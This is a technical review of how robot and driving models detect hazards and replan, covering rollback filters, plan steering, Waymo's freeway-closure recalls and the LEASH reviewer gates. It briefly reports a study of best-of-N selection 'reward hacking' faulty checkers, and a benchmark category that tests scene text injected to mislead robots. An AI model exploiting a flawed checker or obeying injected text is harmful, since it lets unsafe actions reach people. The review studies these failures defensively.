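|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

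In a statistical comparison with unfiltered runs, Cao and colleagues estimated that retreating reduced hazard by about 20 percentage points. The rates in the table differ by 25 points, but retreating left the least hazard by either measure. It also did so with the two other distance rules they tried.

Holding still instead of retreating ruined task performance. The filter overrode ten times as many steps, presumably because the VLA kept outputting movements that the filter rejected. Resampling in place has a similar problem.

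Barrier projection left more hazard because it let the object stay close to the filter's limit. It requires each step to keep at least a fraction 1 − α of the remaining clearance beyond that limit. With α = 0.5, a clearance of 20 mm may shrink to 10 mm, then 5 mm, then 2.5 mm. In theory the clearance never reaches zero, but the object can spend many steps so close to the limit that a small prediction error carries it across. Such an error can occur, for example, because the filter assumes that the object doesn't rotate during the next three steps. With another distance rule, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the hazard rate from 10.9% to 17.7%.

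The 20 mm rule also left no margin for error, because it stopped the object exactly where a hazard began. A second rule required only 10 mm between the object and each terminal, so the object could be 15 mm from both, satisfy the filter and still count as a hazard. With the second rule, sampled search had hazards in 35.9% of runs, more than with no filter.

A wider margin should therefore help the responses that stay close to the VLA's command. In a test with random battery positions and a 30 mm limit, sampled search left hazards in 2.6% of runs and completed 74.5% of tasks, while retreat left hazards in 0.5% of runs and completed 70.3% of tasks. Retreat matters most when space is tight and the margin has to be small.

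These tests used no real batteries, and the filter usually received exact distances from the simulator. When Cao and colleagues added a typical error of 10 mm to the size of the carried object, the hazard rate with both retreat and the 10 mm rule rose from 1.6% to 12.0%. On a real robot, a camera would have to measure that object while the gripper partly covers it.

### Spills, repeated mistakes and loops

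A rollback moves the arm back but can't undo a coffee spill or repair a broken glass. On the way back, the arm may also hit an object that has moved into its earlier path. SafeLoop checks the return path for collisions, but Backtrack just retraces the arm's earlier path.

A VLA that always takes its most likely action will repeat its mistake if it sees the same image from the same position. Small differences in the arm's position or the scene may change the outcome, but a designer can't rely on them. Sampling actions doesn't guarantee a change either, because a VLA may give nearly all of its probability to the same wrong movement.

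The robot can then get caught in a loop in which it reaches for the object, predicts a hazard, backs up and reaches again. SafeLoop limits this with a waiting period between interventions and a maximum number of rollbacks. Landeg and Tambe allowed at most three rollbacks in their main tests. Varying the limit from one to five made no clear difference to π₀.₅'s success.

After the last permitted retreat, Backtrack lets the VLA continue without help until time runs out. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a missed grasp, but when the alarm concerns a collision, the arm should stop or call a person, because several failed retries suggest that the VLA can't do the task safely from there.

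### Comparing plans before the arm moves

Some damage can't be undone, so it would be better to reject a bad plan before the robot executes it. In policy steering, the robot samples several plans, predicts their outcomes and executes the one that fits the task best. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built such a system, FOREWARN, in *From Foresight to Forethought*. In one task, the robot had to serve a cup of water. Its policy had learned to grasp the cup either by the handle or by the rim, with a finger inside the cup, and it didn't reliably choose the handle.

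FOREWARN samples 100 plans from the policy and groups them into six. A world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe after an action, then predicts the outcome of each group. A VLM trained to interpret these predictions describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". The VLM then picks the description that best suits the instruction, and the robot executes the corresponding plan.

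The system includes a world model because VLMs are poor at interpreting raw movement commands. The VLM described 37% of outcomes correctly when it received the commands directly, and about 80% when it used the world model's predictions.

Wu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task on a real arm. They then changed the instructions so that a different plan was correct. In the cup task, for example, they told the robot there was oil on the handle, so it had to grasp the rim.

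| Instruction and method | Cup | Bag of chips | Fork into a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Original, FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Changed, policy alone | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Changed, FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Changed, classifier trained on the original task | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The classifier had matched FOREWARN on the original instructions, but it had learned which outcomes were good only for those instructions. Describing the outcomes in words lets the VLM apply general knowledge, for example that an oily handle is slippery.

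Each choice took 3.7 seconds. FOREWARN also can't succeed if all six plans are bad, and most of its failures came from inaccurate predictions by the world model.

FOREWARN needed training data from the robot's own tasks. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by combining π₀ with a world model and a scoring model that can be used on new tasks without retraining. It chooses among five samples from π₀ and eight simple movements, such as moving left or opening the gripper. Over 80 trials with unfamiliar objects, the success rate rose from 23.75% to 66.25%. Choosing only among π₀'s own samples gave 42.5%, and choosing at random among all 13 candidates never succeeded.

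Each choice took about 13 seconds and covered only five control steps, so a task of 100 steps would need more than four minutes of computing. Cui and colleagues expect evaluating the candidates in parallel to reduce this time a lot. The scoring model also sometimes ranked a worse plan higher because different outcomes looked alike from the single camera. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) adds touch to the world model's predictions, though its VLM still ranks the plans by predicted images.

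### When more samples make the choice worse

Sampling more plans makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one is bad and the checker rates it as good. If 1% of a policy's samples are unsafe plans that the checker rates as excellent, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 5% with five samples and 53% with 75.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with π₀.₅ on 60 simulated tasks. The checker was a second copy of the simulator, to which the researchers added errors such as noisy object positions. With an accurate checker, going from 1 sample to 75 cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5% of runs. With faulty checkers, violations fell only to 9.1%.

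They also looked at individual decisions with noisy object positions, always taking the highest-scoring plan among those the checker classified as safe. The number of unsafe actions that got through rose from 95 with 5 samples to 161 with 75. A stricter rule based on the same predictions wouldn't catch these actions, because the checker had predicted no violation for them.

Choosing randomly among the high-scoring plans, instead of always taking the top one, helped in some cases. Random choice reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the checker underestimated how strongly the arm responds to commands. Khattar and colleagues found no single setting that worked best for all the types of error they tried.

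The checker must also be able to reject every plan. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that an overconfident VLM may pick a plan even when all of them are bad, so they added a "none of the above" option. The VLM assigns a probability to each option, and the software keeps those above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the remaining options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time.

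If one plan remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks the user which outcome they want. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. When users gave vague instructions for placing a cup in a bin, FOREWARN raised success by 15 percentage points over the policy alone, and asking questions added another 15.

The 85% guarantee assumes that the descriptions of the predicted outcomes are accurate, so it doesn't protect against a faulty world model. The robot also has to be able to wait for an answer. An arm holding a cup above a table can usually wait, but an arm about to hit someone has to retreat before asking.

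## Driving models that turn reasoning about a hazard into a new trajectory

A car on a freeway can rarely back away from a hazard or wait for a person's answer, as a robot arm often can, so its replanner has to find a new path forward while traffic keeps moving.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 64 metres to stop under hard braking. If the car behind it is travelling at the same speed and brakes equally hard, it will travel v·t farther after the first car starts braking, where v is the speed and t is the second driver's reaction time. At 30 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 45 metres, so a driver who follows more closely will hit the first car.

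Gaps in neighboring lanes also close quickly. A car 30 metres back in the next lane and travelling 10 m/s faster draws level in three seconds. A lane change that was safe when the camera captured the image can be unsafe by the time a slow model recommends it.

The minimal risk condition is the state an automated car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault, the car may stop in its lane or first move out of traffic, for example onto the shoulder. The minimal risk condition is the closest thing a car has to a recovery set, but it is weaker because another driver can still hit a stopped car. A freeway shoulder is usually a safer place to stop than a traffic lane, but in a construction zone people may be working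 on the shoulder.

### A slow model that advises a fast one

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a fast model and a slow one. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data so the car can react quickly. A vision-language model (VLM), trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets rare and complicated scenes from the camera images. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

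Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so a planner that considered only geometry could drive past. The VLM sends a signal that prompts the car to take a different route or turn around, and the decoder uses that signal to generate the trajectory. Every proposed trajectory then goes to a separate validation layer, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as a hard backstop that tests it against physical constraints and traffic laws. A path past the fire could be legal and free of obstacles, so the car probably depends on the VLM's signal to avoid it.

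The VLM only gives "hints" because Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgment. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car, so the fast encoder has to handle such cases. The full-size models are also too big to run in the car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behavior.

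Waymo has also tried using a single model, a research system called EMMA. Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) lists its weaknesses, including a short video memory and no use of lidar or radar. The company still believes pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, can't meet its safety standard, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Several of its competitors build such systems, so Waymo has an interest in that conclusion. Waymo's two posts about the design that uses a VLM don't give the VLM's response time or report a test with it switched off, so they don't show how much the VLM contributes.

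### One model that writes its reasons and then drives

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) both explains its decision and produces the trajectory. It receives two seconds of images from two front cameras, along with the car's recent motion. A VLM writes a short explanation. A second network uses the explanation and the images to refine random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion convert these pairs into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

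In one example, the car approaches barriers at a construction site. Before the last stage of training, the model's output described an ordinary drive behind a red car on a wet road and didn't mention the barriers. After that stage, the output said that the car was moving right to avoid them.

The whole process takes 99 ms on a high-end GPU, including 70 ms to generate about 40 tokens of explanation. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 2.1 metres in those 70 ms. The explanation has to be short, because 1,000 tokens would take 1.75 seconds at the same rate, and the car would travel more than 50 metres in that time. Larger versions are slower. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.30 seconds per replan for the later Alpamayo-1.5 with four cameras and six sampled trajectories. The same car would travel 69 metres during each replan.

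The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of trajectories that matched their explanation fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency between explanation and trajectory raised that share to 85%. A penalty for unsafe trajectories then reduced close encounters with other road users from 6.2% to 3.7%, with almost no loss of consistency.

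### Scores on recorded and simulated drives

An open-loop test compares the model's predicted path with the path a human driver took in a recording. The model's output never moves the car, so an early mistake can't lead to a worse situation later. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's decision, generates the new camera view and runs the model again.

NVIDIA's open-loop score, minADE₆, is also generous. The model proposes six trajectories, and the score is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest proposal. A car on the road has to choose one trajectory without knowing which is best.

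The table compares Alpamayo-R1 with a version that NVIDIA trained to output trajectories without explanations. It also compares two later models, using NVIDIA's results. The open-loop and closed-loop tests used different scenes.

| Comparison | Open-loop error on difficult scenes | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only → Alpamayo-R1 | 0.994 m → 0.868 m | Left the road: 17 ± 3% → 11 ± 2%; close encounters: 4 ± 3% → 3 ± 2% |
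| Alpamayo-1.5 → Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.916 m → 0.911 m | AlpaSim score (higher is better): 1.37 ± 0.10 → 1.50 ± 0.13 |

NVIDIA describes the drop in close encounters from 4% to 3% as a 25% reduction. The closed-loop test had 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, so the difference is less than one scenario and well within the margin of error. The evidence that explanations help the car stay on the road is stronger. The average distance between at-fault events hardly changed, from 0.86 km without explanations to 0.87 km with them.

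The simulator also tests small corrections better than major replanning. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. To avoid errors from distorted images, NVIDIA excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from its recorded path, about the width of a freeway lane. A car that swerves across two lanes to avoid a hazard could therefore crash without affecting the score. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* has since introduced simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

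Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA suggests using it to train smaller models that can run in a vehicle. Its closed-loop score doesn't measure how well those smaller models would drive.

### Models that recognize a hazard and still hit it

Cercola and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo-1.5 brakes for a stopped vehicle by placing one 40 metres ahead in the car's lane in 24 simulated scenes. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five, although gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

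An inserted vehicle might look artificial, so the team also stopped a vehicle that was already in the scene. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the other vehicle kept going, but still hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

In matched scenes from another simulator, a simple classifier could tell from the model's visual features whether an obstacle was present, with an AUC of 0.998 (1 is perfect), so poor vision doesn't explain the result. The planned distance depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the forward part of the plan about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

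The explanations also had little influence on the planned motion. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways, eight metres ahead of the car, raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres.

Cercola and colleagues then corrected the trajectory while the model was generating it. The model refines a trajectory x in small steps, and they added a term to each step:

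xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − η·∇E(xₖ).

Here v is the model's own refinement, E is a penalty that increases as the path runs past a safe stopping point, and η sets how strongly the penalty pushes the path back. The stopping point is at

d_safe = d − ℓ − L − b,

where d is the distance to the obstacle's center, ℓ is half the obstacle's length, L is the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and b is a safety buffer. If these are 20, 2.5, 4 and 2 metres, the car may travel 11.5 metres.

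With this correction, the car hit the stopped vehicle in none of the 24 scenes, so the model was able to produce a safe stop. The calculation added only 3.8 ms. However, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and kept the correction on throughout. When they estimated the position from the model's own visual features, the correction still worked at new locations in one simulator. In the closed-loop simulator, the estimates were unreliable, and even after retraining they didn't reliably distinguish a stopped vehicle from a moving one. A car that confuses the two could brake hard for ordinary traffic and cause a rear-end collision.

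The problem would hardly have been noticeable on recorded drives, where the same model's trajectories overlapped a stationary object in only 2.5% of samples. Most of the objects were cars parked at the curb, which didn't require braking. Human drivers usually slow down early, so recordings rarely include a car still approaching a blocked lane at speed.

### Whether the trajectory follows the explanation

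The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some driving models derive their text and their trajectory from the same visual features without using the text to plan. The Alpamayo models pass the text to the network that generates the trajectory, but the text can still have little effect on the trajectory.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation affects its planned path. They edited the explanation, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and left the images unchanged. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning, since any new wording can shift the path slightly. Changing the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA, another model,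 deleting the text moved the path more than changing its meaning did.

They also checked whether the car ended up to the left or right as the model's text had stated. With Alpamayo-1.5 it did in 71 of 155 scenes and with Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both close to chance. With AutoVLA it did in 187 of 202. The check is crude, because a bend in the road can move the car sideways more than a small correction within the lane. AutoVLA's result shows that text and trajectory can agree even when the text has little effect on the trajectory.

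These figures seem to conflict with the 85% consistency that NVIDIA reported. NVIDIA tested a small version of Alpamayo-R1, using a rule that compared the text with the planned changes in steering and speed, not with the side on which the path ended. Still, Alpamayo-1.5, which had received reinforcement learning, scored about the same in this test as the Alpamayo-R1 version, which had not.

In a more extreme test, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory explanations for the same scene, including ones for emergency braking and hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical trajectories as long as they had either camera images or the car's recent motion.

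A safety system therefore shouldn't approve a trajectory just because the explanation sounds right. It could compare the explanation with the trajectory while the car is driving, but *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, while the trajectory is only a list of coordinates. To check a trajectory against the instruction "yield to the cyclist", the software needs the cyclist's position. Waymo's validation layer avoids this problem by checking the trajectory directly.

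### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

A closed freeway lane is a semantic hazard because it can be smooth, empty and wide enough for a car. In April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, issued a recall in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

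The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes, joined by "and/or". The cars could fail to recognize the construction zone, which is a detection problem. They could also give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a replanning problem, because the car escapes one danger by driving into another. The filing's description doesn't separate the incidents by cause.

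On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the Route 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

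The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued a second recall over closed lanes later in November and was still working on the remedy.

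The DMV's and Waymo's statements show that the complete system let cars drive into closed lanes and that the first fix was not enough, but they do not attribute the November incidents to the VLM or any other single component. Waymo says its validation layer monitors every proposed trajectory, so that layer presumably allowed the ones that led into closed lanes.

Two other recalls concern cars that responded to a hazard, but not enough. In one, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The other followed a May 8 crash described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward into a collision. To avoid this kind of crash, a replanner has to store the reason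 for a stop even after that reason is out of view.

### What an overall crash rate can show

Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). An earlier version of the comparison covered more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025 and compared Waymo with an average human driver covering the same distance in the cities where it operates. This is good evidence about the kind of driving that makes up most of those miles, which is probably city driving, because Waymo started freeway rides only in 2025 and offered them in five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

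Crash rates are also more informative than crash counts when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

But an average can hide a rare hazard almost completely. Suppose the cars meet a closed freeway lane on one mile in 100,000, and they crash 100 times as often on those miles as on others. The overall crash rate would rise by only 0.1%, and an 82% reduction in crashes would still round to 82%.

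Crash rates don't include near misses. AutoSpies counts 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which led to a collision, so they didn't change Waymo's injury-crash rate. The lack of collisions also doesn't prove that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each incident independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, all 11 would still pass without one about 5% of the time. The three cars that entered the same closure on November 5 were probably not independent, which makes the evidence of safety even weaker.

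For the DMV to lift the ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

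## General-purpose models that revise a robot's plan step by step

Unlike a car on a freeway, a robot arm putting away groceries can usually stop between movements. These pauses give a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra time to assess the scene before choosing each movement, so it can revise the plan at every step instead of only after a risk is detected.

### How the loop works

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the model Astra control robot arms through five software tools. Observe returns camera images and the arm's position, including records from earlier in the run. Reference supplies an optional demonstration. To move the arm with Act, the model specifies how far to move and rotate the gripper, how wide to open it, and how long the controller may keep trying. Act then returns new images and the distance by which the arm missed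 its target. When the task appears complete, the model calls Status to check. If it is complete, Finish ends the run. Otherwise the model continues until the budget runs out.

In this setup, replanning just means choosing a different next command. The controller checks that the joints can make the movement but doesn't guarantee a collision-free path, so the model has to plan around obstacles itself. Astra completed 40% of the real-robot tasks without task-specific training. It completed 11.1% of a set of simulated tasks that required precise alignment and coordinated rotation.

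Astra often corrects its own mistakes. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had it state the purpose of each movement on 12 benchmarks, so that a second copy of the model could judge every movement separately. Almost half of the successful runs (49.8%) contained at least one failed movement. Astra eventually corrected 57.7% of the failed movements they analyzed, for instance by reopening the gripper and grasping a block again. It corrected only about a third of the failures in which an object missed its final position or a contact didn't have the intended effect. In 9.5% of the grasp failures, the gripper was already empty and Astra carried on as if it still held the object. These labels are approximate, since the judge agreed with human annotators on whether a movement succeeded in 79% of 400 test movements, and in over 90% after the annotators reconsidered the disagreements.

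To prevent damage that can't be undone, such as a phone dropped into water, the model has to revise the plan before it acts.

### Checking the scene before each step

Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, compared replanning before and after a failure. Before each subtask, such as "put the mug in the coffee machine", their system builds a scene graph, which lists the visible objects, their states and the relations between them. It compares this graph with stored graphs of scenes in which the same subtask was possible. The similarity is

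S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc)/3,

where S_node measures how well the objects and their states match, S_edge is the share of relations that appear in both graphs, and S_struc measures whether each object has about as many relations as before.

Suppose the stored graph contains a mug near a coffee machine, and the new graph also has a cup inside the machine and near the mug. Two of the three objects match, so S_node is about 0.67, and one of the three relations matches, so S_edge is about 0.33. If S_struc is 0.5, then S is also 0.5, well below the 0.85 threshold used in the main tests.

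GPT-4o then reads both graphs and decides whether the difference matters. If it doesn't, the robot continues and stores the new graph for later comparisons. If it does, GPT-4o explains the problem, and another query turns the explanation into new steps. In this example, the robot puts down the mug, moves the cup to the counter, picks up the mug again and puts it in the machine.

The team tested this in simulated homes on 68 cases from an existing collection called RoboFail, all with problems that were visible beforehand, and on 150 cases of their own:

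| When the robot replans | Success on RoboFail cases | Success on the team's own cases | Average time on the team's own cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 109 s |
| After the whole task | 66% | 59% | 195 s |
| After a step has failed | 69% | 67% | 169 s |
| Before each step, with GPT-4o judging the camera images | 49% | 50% | 210 s |
| Before each step, with scene graphs | 74% | 79% | 143 s |

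Replanning early helps only if the check is accurate. When GPT-4o judged the images directly, the robot did worse than when it waited for a failure. With scene graphs, the robot did better than when it waited, and it saved time, presumably because it had fewer mistakes to undo. Its lead on RoboFail was only three cases out of 68, which could be chance. Its lead of 18 cases out of 150 on the team's own set is more convincing, although the team designed that set to test early detection.

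Without the reasoning step, success fell from 75.67% to 37.67%, because the system still replanned after an alarm but had no explanation of what to fix.

The stored graphs could also spread a mistake. If GPT-4o wrongly accepts a dangerous scene, the system stores it as a good example, and similar scenes will then pass without the model checking them again. The system checks only at the start of each subtask, so it would miss a cat that jumps into a basket while the arm is moving toward the basket.

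A robot can also prepare its corrections in advance. In *From Reaction to Anticipation*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) anticipate errors such as a tilted cup or a loosely held bottle before the robot starts, to avoid a slow VLM query after each failure.

### Ranking steps by collision risk

In *Safe Planner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network in simulation to estimate how many collisions each skill, such as picking or placing, would cause with each object. Software turns the estimates into a ranking in words, for example that picking up the bowl is safest and picking up the apple is next. GPT-4V uses the ranking, the goal and the current image to choose a skill, then chooses again once that skill has finished.

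In one test, the robot had to fetch a strawberry box from under a tomato can. Without the ranking, the planner sent the robot straight for the box, and it hit the can and another object. The robot moved the can away first when the planner used the ranking.

The ranking reduced collisions in all six simulated settings. In the most crowded setting, average collisions over 100 runs fell from 10.6 to 6.2, with almost no change in task success. In another, collisions fell from 5.4 to 4.3, but success also fell from 80% to 73%, since a longer plan has more steps that can fail. On a real arm, with ten runs per setting, the average collision score fell from 2.0 to 0.2 with three objects on the table and from 4.2 to 1.0 with five. With seven objects piled closely together, success rose from 0% to 70%, because the arm could reach its target only after clearing the other objects away.

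But a ranking puts some step first even when every step is dangerous, so GPT-4V can't use it to detect when it should stop. The network also counts only collisions, so it would not treat lowering a phone into a bowl of water as dangerous.

### The three gates in LEASH

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with hazards like the phone in the water. Their system puts a reviewer between the robot and the general-purpose model that plans its movements. By default, the reviewer is Jev, a decision model, which outputs a score for a fixed question instead of writing text. The reviewer checks the plan at three points, which the researchers call gates.

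The task gate checks the user's instruction against the current camera images before planning starts, and a rejection ends the task. The action gate checks each movement or skill that the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or pours, because a spot that was clear when the skill began may no longer be clear. If the action gate or the commit gate rejects a step, the planner looks at the scene again and must either propose a different step or end the task.

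In one simulated task, the robot has to put a cup of water on a coaster, and there is a laptop between the cup and the coaster. The task gate approves the instruction. The planner proposes a straight path over the laptop, which the action gate rejects, and then a detour, which it approves. When the cup is above the coaster, the commit gate checks the scene once more before the gripper opens.

Jev scores each step from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A step must score above 0.5 to pass the task or action gate, but only above 0.3 to pass the commit gate. A score of 0.4 would therefore block a movement but allow the gripper to open, even though dropping a cup is harder to undo than most movements.

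When a gate rejects a step, the planner receives only the rejection, not the score or the reason. This probably makes it harder to find a better step, judging by the results from Yu and colleagues. To help, the planner and the gates share a written policy of 13 rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids.

### RoboRisk: the tests and overall results

Zhu and colleagues also built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks, which they ran three times each, and 13 tasks on a physical arm, which they ran once each. Robocurve's tests of dangerous instructions measured only whether a model refused, but RoboRisk also includes tasks that the robot should finish in a safer way:

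| Category | Example | What counts as a safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level Refusal | Put a phone in a bowl of water | Refusing, or stopping in time |
| Plan Repair | Carry a cup to a coaster when a laptop is in the way | Finishing the task safely |
| Execution-time Hazard | A cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell | Stopping safely in time |
| Sequential Memory | Move a hot pan, then put it in the user's hands | Finishing the safe requests and refusing the dangerous one |

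A fifth category, Injection, tests whether text in the scene can mislead the robot, and the models almost always ignored such text.

People reviewed every run and labeled it as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. Harm includes danger without damage, such as carrying milk over a power strip without spilling any, so the harm rates are not accident rates.

The table shows results without LEASH and with it:

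| Planner | Harm, simulation | Safe success, simulation | Harm, physical robot | Safe success, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0% | 78.99% → 80.80% | 15.38% → 0% | 69.23% → 84.62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% | 38.46% → 0% | 46.15% → 84.62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.08% → 0% | 53.85% → 84.62% |
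| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% | 15.38% → 0% | 61.54% → 84.62% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.92% → 38.46% | 23.08% → 53.85% |

LEASH lowered the harm rate in every case, but Grok and GPT-6 Luna remained dangerous. Both often failed to follow the policy. Part of their harm also came from clumsy motion, and a gate that checks whether a proposed movement makes sense gives little protection against that. Grok hit the tabletop and the wrist camera. Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early trials that Zhu and colleagues left it out of the physical tests.

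A low harm rate is not very informative without the success rate. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs, but it succeeded safely in only 28.2% of them and never completed a Plan Repair task.

### Whether the robot finds another way

Plan Repair is the best test of replanning because the robot has to finish the task by a safe route. The next table converts the simulated results into numbers of runs, with and without LEASH. Each planner had 63 Plan Repair runs and 45 Execution-time Hazard runs.

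| Planner | Plan Repair: harm | Plan Repair: finished safely | Plan Repair: safe but unfinished | Sudden hazard: harm | Sudden hazard: stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 → 0 | 36 → 38 | 7 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 39 → 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33 → 4 | 27 → 31 | 3 → 28 | 4 → 0 | 37 → 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 → 9 | 4 → 6 | 14 → 48 | 35 → 8 | 7 → 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 → 6 | 23 → 34 | 26 → 23 | 8 → 9 | 29 → 28 |

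With Astra, LEASH reduced the number of harmful Plan Repair runs by 20, but only two more runs finished the task, so most of the harmful runs were replaced by unfinished ones. The same happened with Sol and Luna. Only Gemini finished many more tasks with LEASH than without it.

The reviewer seems to be part of the reason. When GPT-6 Luna replaced Jev as the reviewer of Astra's steps, Astra finished 55 of the 63 runs, still without harm, so Jev was probably rejecting some safe routes. Zhu and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of the steps approved by Jev's action and commit gates were safe when Astra or Sol was the planner. They couldn't label the rejected steps because those steps never ran, so this figure doesn't show how many safe steps the gates blocked.

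Astra's overall success rate in simulation doesn't show this. Astra had a net gain of five successes in 276 runs. It gained ten in Task-level Refusal, all of them refusals or timely stops, two in Plan Repair and one in Execution-time Hazard. It lost eight in Sequential Memory, where it had caused no harm to begin with.

The physical tests give better evidence of rerouting. In two of the four Plan Repair tasks, the robot had to carry a cup of milk past a phone or a power strip. Astra, Sol, Opus and Gemini finished none of these eight runs safely without LEASH and all eight with it.

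However, the shared policy prohibits carrying open liquid containers over moisture-sensitive objects and requires a route around them, which describes both tasks almost exactly. The models without LEASH received no policy, so this rule alone might explain the improvement. Zhu and colleagues judged that fully testing each component would take too many resources, and their results can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the gates. If the rules account for most of the improvement, the robot would be less likely to detour around a hazard that no rule covers.

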